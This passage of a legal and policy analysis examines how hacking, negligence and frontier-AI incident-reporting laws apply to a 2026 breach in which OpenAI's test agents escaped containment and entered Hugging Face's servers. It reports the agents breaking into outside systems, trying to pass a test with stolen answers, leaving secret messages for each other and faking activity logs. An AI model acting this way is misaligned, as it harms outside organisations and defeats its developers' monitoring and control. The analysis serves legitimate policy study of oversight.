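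Legally, what OpenAI's employees knew beforehand matters more than what the agents were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in.

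Other developers have had similar failures. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during the company's own tests, and that two had not noticed. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it, so the courts would never have heard of those two cases if Anthropic had not reviewed its records.

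### The federal hacking law, clause by clause

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, is the main federal law against hacking. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers think it would probably have covered everything the agents did if a human had done it. The relevant offences differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended.

| Provision | What the defendant must have done | State of mind |
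|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information | Intended the access |
| 1030(a)(4) | Accessed a computer without authorisation, furthered a fraud and gained something of value | Knew of the access and intended to defraud |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sent out a program, code or command that damaged a computer | Knew of the sending and intended the damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and damaged it | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
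| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | Intended the access; no mental state needed for the damage |

Most of (a)(2) would be easy to prove, because the agents obtained information from Hugging Face's computers without its permission. The obstacle is intention. Courts judge a company's intention by what its employees intended, and OpenAI's employees intended the models to attack practice targets. Courts sometimes transfer an intention from one target to another, which is why someone who shoots at an enemy and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But the shooter's original intention was criminal, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test systems.

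The fraud offence in (a)(4) fits even less well, because if the agents were trying to cheat anyone, it was OpenAI. Under (a)(5)(A), prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to cause damage. They might also struggle to show any damage, which the Act defines as impairment of data or systems. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, though the agents' other activity on Hugging Face's servers might qualify as damage.

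Lawyers who think the CFAA can reach OpenAI rely mostly on (a)(5)(B). Cohen and colleagues argue that the company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk, because it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off safeguards and left the model some connection to the outside world. Their case for recklessness is convincing, especially given the warnings that OpenAI missed.

But recklessness about the damage is enough under (a)(5)(B) only if the prosecutor also proves that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. The provision suits a hacker who breaks into a hospital's systems to look around and recklessly crashes them. OpenAI, by contrast, may have been careless about whether a break-in would happen at all. Even (a)(5)(C), which requires no proof of the defendant's state of mind about the damage, requires intentional access.

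Prosecutors could try to prove intention from knowledge, since the law often treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain. If OpenAI's staff had realised in early July that their agents were routinely entering other people's computers, and had let the test run, a jury might conclude that they intended the next entry. Alston & Bird's lawyers similarly think that criminal intent would be hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but less so if the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. They wrote this in July, before OpenAI published its account of the warnings. The case would depend largely on whether particular employees had understood those warnings and carried on, because an employee who had never put them together could not have known that a break-in was practically certain.

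Victims can also sue under 1030(g), and they need to prove only that their claim is more likely true than not, rather than beyond reasonable doubt as prosecutors must. Victims usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, one of the requirements listed in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The cost of investigating a break-in counts toward that amount. Hugging Face could probably meet this requirement more easily than the others.

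Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under this provision on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. The text makes that difficult because a plaintiff must have suffered from "a violation" of the Act, so the requirement of intentional access applies in civil suits too. Congress also barred suits under 1030(g) for the negligent design or manufacture of software. An AI developer such as OpenAI would surely cite this bar if a plaintiff complained that its model was badly built, but the plaintiff could reply that the complaint was about how the company had run the test.

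### A worm, a car and a shopping assistant

No court has decided how the CFAA applies to an AI agent that breaks into a computer without anyone's instructions. Lawyers have looked for guidance in three cases.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released onto the early internet in 1988. It copied itself from machine to machine far faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction, although he hadn't wanted to damage anything. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the program did its harm without further direction from its creator. The case does rule out the defence that nobody is responsible when a program acts by itself. But the court held that the prosecution had to prove Morris intended to gain access, though not that he intended the damage. His intention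 to gain access was plain because he had written the program to get into other people's computers.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a driver claimed that a remote software update had damaged his car. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. The decision shows that a large company, not only a hacker, can face a claim over automated access that does unintended damage. But it only weakly supports a case against OpenAI, because Porsche deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars. The court also ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true.

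The most recent case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about AI agents, although far less dangerous ones. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued. A district judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it on August 4.

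The appeals court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They sent instructions to the customer's browser, which carried them out. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In their view, the CFAA concerns access by people, and the agent was "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard*).

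This reasoning may make it easier to establish who broke into Hugging Face. If an agent is a tool, then its user accessed Hugging Face, and OpenAI is the only candidate because it was running the agents itself, with no customer involved. But a tool can't intend anything, so prosecutors would still have to find intent in a human being, and the rule of lenity would discourage a court from stretching the statute to help them. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, and Amazon has asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

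### Whether the gap is in the law or in its enforcement

An offence may fit even though no one has been convicted. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, which in this case would run to July 2031, and a victim has two years to sue under the CFAA. When an NPR host asked Rachael Myrow why California was acting against OpenAI if a federal law already criminalised such hacks, she described a Federal Trade Commission investigation and the work of other states. Her report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), mentions no federal charge.

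In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The risk of prosecution may well have grown, but an executive order can't change what a prosecutor has to prove. The order's wording also describes a person who uses AI to break in, and OpenAI's case is unusual because nobody was doing that.

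Mishcon de Reya's lawyers see a possible gap in the law. They point to the British Computer Misuse Act 1990, whose basic offence requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and ask whether legislators should make it a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. The CFAA has much the same gap. On the most natural reading, none of its access offences fits unless evidence emerges that OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing. No court has ruled on the question, so a court could still disagree.

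The gap is narrower if people die. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise, though nobody at the company had wanted a fire. A developer whose agents shut down a hospital's computers could face similar charges if patients died and the company had been reckless enough. Homicide law can therefore punish a company for harm that no person intended, which the hacking law mostly can't, but only after someone has died. It may not deter a large company much either, since PG&E's criminal fine was about $3.5 million.

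### Negligence, and what AB 316 changes

Civil law can cover more of these cases, because negligence requires only carelessness about a foreseeable harm, not intention. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described its agents as able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both statements can be true. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the handbrake hasn't directed the car to roll into a shop, but still has to pay for the damage.

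Foreseeability will also get easier to prove. Before July 2026, a developer could plausibly have said that nothing like this had ever happened. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers expect the next company to find that harder to argue, and experts cited by the Independent Tribune expect break-ins to become more frequent. Developers can still reply that they took reasonable measures, but courts have yet to define what counts as reasonable. Hugging Face's bill for investigators may also count as purely financial harm, which, as Ramakrishnan noted, negligence law seldom covers.

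California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, helps plaintiffs with one part of this. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' independent decisions broke the link between its conduct and the injury, much as a thief's unexpected crime might lead a court to excuse a careless shopkeeper.

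Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame, as the Independent Tribune explains. The plaintiff still has to show that the defendant was careless. Alston & Bird notes that the law applies to civil liability and doesn't alter federal criminal law, so it doesn't change the CFAA's intent requirement. It also applies only when the AI has already harmed a plaintiff.

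The first suit over the breach will test how far AB 316 reaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on September 29, 2026. It claims that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to rule out the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

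LASST has chosen a better statute than the CFAA, because "causes to be accessed" describes what OpenAI did fairly well. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and taking away a defence doesn't prove that. LASST seems to recognise this, since it also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The Ninth Circuit read the state law in Perplexity's favour as well, though Californian courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law. A more basic problem is that the state law gives the right to sue to the owner of the affected computer or data, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, which isn't suing.

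### California's case against OpenAI

A state can act even if the victim is unwilling to sue. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in September 2026 and then served a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very general laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

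One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own internal policies. This resembles an ordinary claim of misleading advertising and may be the easiest part to prove. But it is a poor foundation for safety law, because a developer could avoid such a claim by promising less. Promising less would not answer the accusation that OpenAI's testing was itself unlawful or unfair, but that accusation raises the harder question of what OpenAI should have done.

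The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. If a judge agrees, the remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. In a lead paint case, Californian courts used this remedy to make manufacturers pay for removing the paint from older houses, whether or not a child there had been poisoned. This is the closest the general law comes to a rule that applies before harm occurs. But lead paint was a known poison with a known fix. A judge who ordered OpenAI to make its testing safe would have to decide what safe testing is, without a regulator's standard to follow.

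OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also listed the company's responses, including stronger safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The 1932 tugboat case shows that pointing to other companies is a weak legal defence. It may also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because if everyone had seen the problem, OpenAI should have seen it too.

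The money at stake looks small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it isn't obvious how much OpenAI earned from an internal test.

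The suit may be more valuable for the information it brings out. California says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time the state sued, though whether any law required it to report them is a separate question. Not all of the incidents were attacks on outsiders, and OpenAI says none of the others was as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account, because each side can demand the other's documents. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account private.

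Other authorities have not gone as far. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories for dangers to consumers, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states that is seeking information from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition believes the company may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. It also wants the testing to stop until OpenAI can show that it is safe, though its letter can't compel OpenAI to stop.

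By mid-November, four months after the agents entered Hugging Face, no court had ruled on California's claims. On September 20, according to the state, an agent again got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run went on for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If California wins, a court order might prevent the next incident, which a fine for the last one would not do. Suing only after a first incident is tolerable when a company loses some datasets and a few weeks of its engineers' time, but the suit would have started no earlier if that incident had shut down a power grid.

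In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in the most direct attempt so far to make general law cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their main evidence of danger is statements by the companies and their leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites warnings about bioweapons and loss of control, and a statement Anthropic made to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

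The lawsuit seems unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may meet that test, because California's Supreme Court has let organisations do so by showing that they spent their own resources responding to the practice they are challenging. But the nonprofits would then be asking one judge to decide how five companies may develop frontier AI, and California courts can decline to issue an injunction that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy.

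## Whether laws written for catastrophe also wait for someone to be hurt

General law fits the Hugging Face breach badly because a hacking charge usually depends on what a person intended and a negligence suit requires an injured plaintiff. Frontier AI laws seem to fit better because they list loss of control as a danger and require developers to plan for it, but they mostly require developers to report an incident only after a model has killed or injured someone. In August 2026, a California official said the breach had not triggered that duty.

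### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

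SB 1047 would have imposed this negligence standard before anyone had a reason to sue. But amendments in August 2024 moved even this bill towards waiting for harm. Under them, the attorney general could have collected the main penalties only for a violation that harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model they release.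 The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said the bill would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed.

These duties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. The framework must cover models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades the developer's oversight. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nothing goes wrong.

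In the few weeks before SB 53 passed, legislators weakened it to satisfy opponents, according to the committee's list of changes. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

### What SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk

The law's definition of catastrophic risk has several parts, and the breach satisfies most of them.

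| Part | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Foreseeable and material | Arguably foreseeable, given the warnings OpenAI missed |
| Developer's activity | Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model | Yes: OpenAI was using its own models |
| Contribution | The activity would "materially contribute" to the harm | Yes, for the harm that occurred |
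| Size | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion | Nowhere near |
| Number of events | A single incident | Yes |
| Route | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or user | The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control |

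The list of routes avoids the problem that defeats most hacking charges, which is the need to find a person who intended the attack. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". That test is a little awkward because murder requires a state of mind, and a court would have to imagine one for the model. Evading control also counts as a route, even if the model does nothing that resembles a crime.

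Limiting the definition to a single incident excludes some very large losses. If criminals used one model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 businesses, none of the $2 billion total would count unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Yet Weil's liability scheme relies on warnings such as a run of smaller attacks.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share prices. The exclusion for public information is sensible if a model merely repeats a textbook, because that gives an attacker no extra help. It is harder to apply if a model combines facts from fifty published papers into a plan, because the plan itself may never have been published.

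This definition describes the size of disaster that developers have to plan for, so it doesn't require one to have happened. A high threshold is a relatively small problem in planning, because precautions against a disaster that kills 60 people will often prevent one that kills six.

### The incidents that developers must report

Actual harm becomes important with "critical safety incidents", which a frontier developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank also known as LawAI. (The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.) The definition has four categories:

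- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
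- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's best model. The theft itself injures nobody, so these laws don't require the company to report it. The duty would begin when someone used the stolen model to hurt people, by which time officials could do much less about the theft.

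The rule for emergencies has the same gap. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But an escaped model that is about to injure someone for the first time is not a critical safety incident unless it has also deceived its developer. Without that deception, on the most literal reading, the 24-hour rule applies only after the model has already injured someone. A company would probably call the police before then anyway, and other laws might require it to, but the frontier law would not.

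One argument for requiring an injury is that people can usually agree on whether someone has been hurt, while "loss of control" has no settled meaning. A company might also reasonably fear having to report every time a model ignored an instruction. Arnold and Llerena accept that concepts such as deception and loss of control are hard to define, but they think a report takes little enough effort that legislators can ask for many more of them. They would require one whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. The narrow categories could then trigger more burdensome disclosures. Agencies would need the power to revise the list as they learned which events mattered.

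### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the breach was reportable only if it met every part of the deception category. Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and found some doubt about each part.

Their first doubt was whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might just have been using every available means to solve the task. It wasn't clear from public reports at the time whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in late August that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs that a developer uses to monitor its models is deception in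 the ordinary sense of the word.

The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply either, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. They described the breach, with its limited cost and lack of injuries, as "quite attenuated" from the mass deaths or destruction that the statute covers. One can argue the opposite, because the breach followed two of SB 53's three routes to catastrophe, and anyone who had thought such an event unlikely in June had good reason to reconsider in August. The word "materially" leaves room for either answer, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

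California's emergency office agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This was about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents disclosed later, including ones at Anthropic and Meta in which models entered other organisations' systems.

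A spokesperson for the office defended the law, telling the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for a phishing email or a stolen laptop, but it doesn't fit this breach, in which a company's own frontier models did the hacking. A lower threshold would not obviously overwhelm the office, since a small staff could read a report on each of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged.

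The reports required by SB 53 would be very short. They must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI volunteered far more than that. Even so, the outside investigators it let in could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would cover, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. If a law covered the breach but required only a paragraph about it, officials would still have to rely on the company for the rest.

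Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A narrow reporting trigger makes compliance hard to check, because a state that receives no reports can't easily tell whether there was nothing to report.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The text of the vetoed bill mostly supports him on reporting. It would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, and it defined one as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two of the four were a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the breach fits both. The definition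 didn't require deception or injury, and it made no exception for evaluations.

OpenAI could still have contested the word "increases" by arguing that the breach was evidence of an existing danger and added nothing to it. SB 53's wording is broader on this one point, since an incident only has to demonstrate an increased risk. But OpenAI's argument would have been weak, because the risk of serious damage was surely higher while hundreds of agents were loose on another company's servers than while they were contained.

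It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. The bill required developers to assess a model's dangers and put safeguards in place before using it, but exempted use that was exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. The agents escaped during an evaluation, though a prosecutor could have argued that a test with reduced safeguards and poor containment was not a reasonable one, and a court would have had to decide. Being able to shut a model down helps only when someone realises it needs shutting down, and these agents were inside Hugging Face for days.

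Audits might have done more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047 would have begun setting up mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent such incidents. But the first audits were due in 2026, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environment by July. A former OpenAI employee claimed only that SB 1047 would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for legislators to strengthen SB 53.

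### The European rule

American states and foreign governments still disagree on "key definitions and questions of scope", as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes in a comparison that includes the EU's AI Act. On incidents, the Act has a much lower threshold than SB 53, but it too mostly waits for harm. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

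- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. One death is enough to require a report, and the Act sets no minimum amount of damage. Because incidents that lead to harm indirectly also count, a developer might have to report its model's part in a single suicide, which is far short of a catastrophe. Even so, the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. It disrupted no critical infrastructure, and copying five datasets is hardly serious harm to property. If the agents had taken personal data, the clause on fundamental rights might have applied.

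A different problem is that one of the models involved was unreleased. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models help with this because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and including later development, both before and after release. An internal test is therefore not automatically outside the rules. But the Act's duties generally apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer's duties for a model it never releases are less clear.

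The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, comes closer to covering the breach. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, and it mentions cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of attacks on the developer, but the wording could cover a model that breaks out and attacks someone else. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials could learn about an American company's accident from the Commission.

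### Three federal texts and one event

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals, and they would treat the breach quite differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, copies SB 53's four categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so unauthorised access to weights and "loss of control of such model" would each be reportable even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The printed text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

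The breach would almost certainly have been reportable under this bill. The bill's remaining weakness is that it never defines loss of control. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, a lead sponsor, lists the phrase without defining it. A developer could therefore claim that an agent that briefly exceeded its instructions was never out of control. The new official who would run the system could require more detail in each report than SB 53 does. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

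The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines loss of control much more fully. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitoring mechanism or changing its own safety restrictions. Such a scenario is a "covered incident" even if nobody is hurt, and so is sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a monitoring system. Other unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to restrict the system or shut it down.

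All of this applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. The printed text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters can't have had it in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, ten days later.

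A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill says that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke into those servers. The exclusion is useful because developers would test less if they had to report every fault that a test was meant to find. SB 53 serves that purpose more precisely by exempting only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

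The Kill Switch Act might also miss unreleased models. It covers a company that offers a technology to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If each model counts as a separate technology, the Act would not cover a model still in the laboratory, because it has no customers or revenue. A court might well reject that reading, but the drafters could easily rule it out themselves.

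Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, stays closest to SB 53. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. The draft builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the bill keeps that rule, whether the Hugging Face breach counts as an incident would be as doubtful as it is in California. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November 5 note from the law firm Baker Botts, describes the text as an early, private draft.

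| Text | Status | What a developer must report | Need anyone be harmed? | The breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | No | Probably covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted | Stolen weights, catastrophe, loss of control, deception | Yes, except for deception | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incidents | Mostly yes | Doubtful; the Code of Practice may cover it |
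| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | The same four categories as SB 53 | Only for catastrophe | Almost certainly covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, loss of control, large unintended harm | Only for unintended harm | Probably excluded as testing |
| AEGIS Act | Private draft | Critical safety incidents | Yes for loss of control, if it follows Anthropic's framework | Doubtful |

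### When the government could stop a model

Most criticism of the AEGIS draft has been about a different trigger, the one for blocking a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not step in if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, or if the danger was fraud.

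This threshold is high, but a risk can meet it before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for its own power to suspend a model. It makes sense to set a higher threshold for the government to switch off a product that millions of people use than for it to request a one-page report. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths, because officials might know that a model can help make a pathogen and that its safeguards are poor, but be unable to show that an attack is close.

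The AEGIS draft also makes the emergency power harder to use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before suspending a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In a longer comment reproduced in TheZvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit the emergency power, because a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad".

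Anthropic has some reason for that worry. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30. The government had in effect quickly taken two models off the market under a general law that required no injury and no finding about 50 deaths. But the controls restricted who could use the models and set no safety standard.

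Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that TheZvi reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That bar would be considerably lower than the leaked text's, because a judge could compare a model's abilities with its safeguards without deciding whether a disaster was imminent. Cimino agreed that parts of the draft could be improved.

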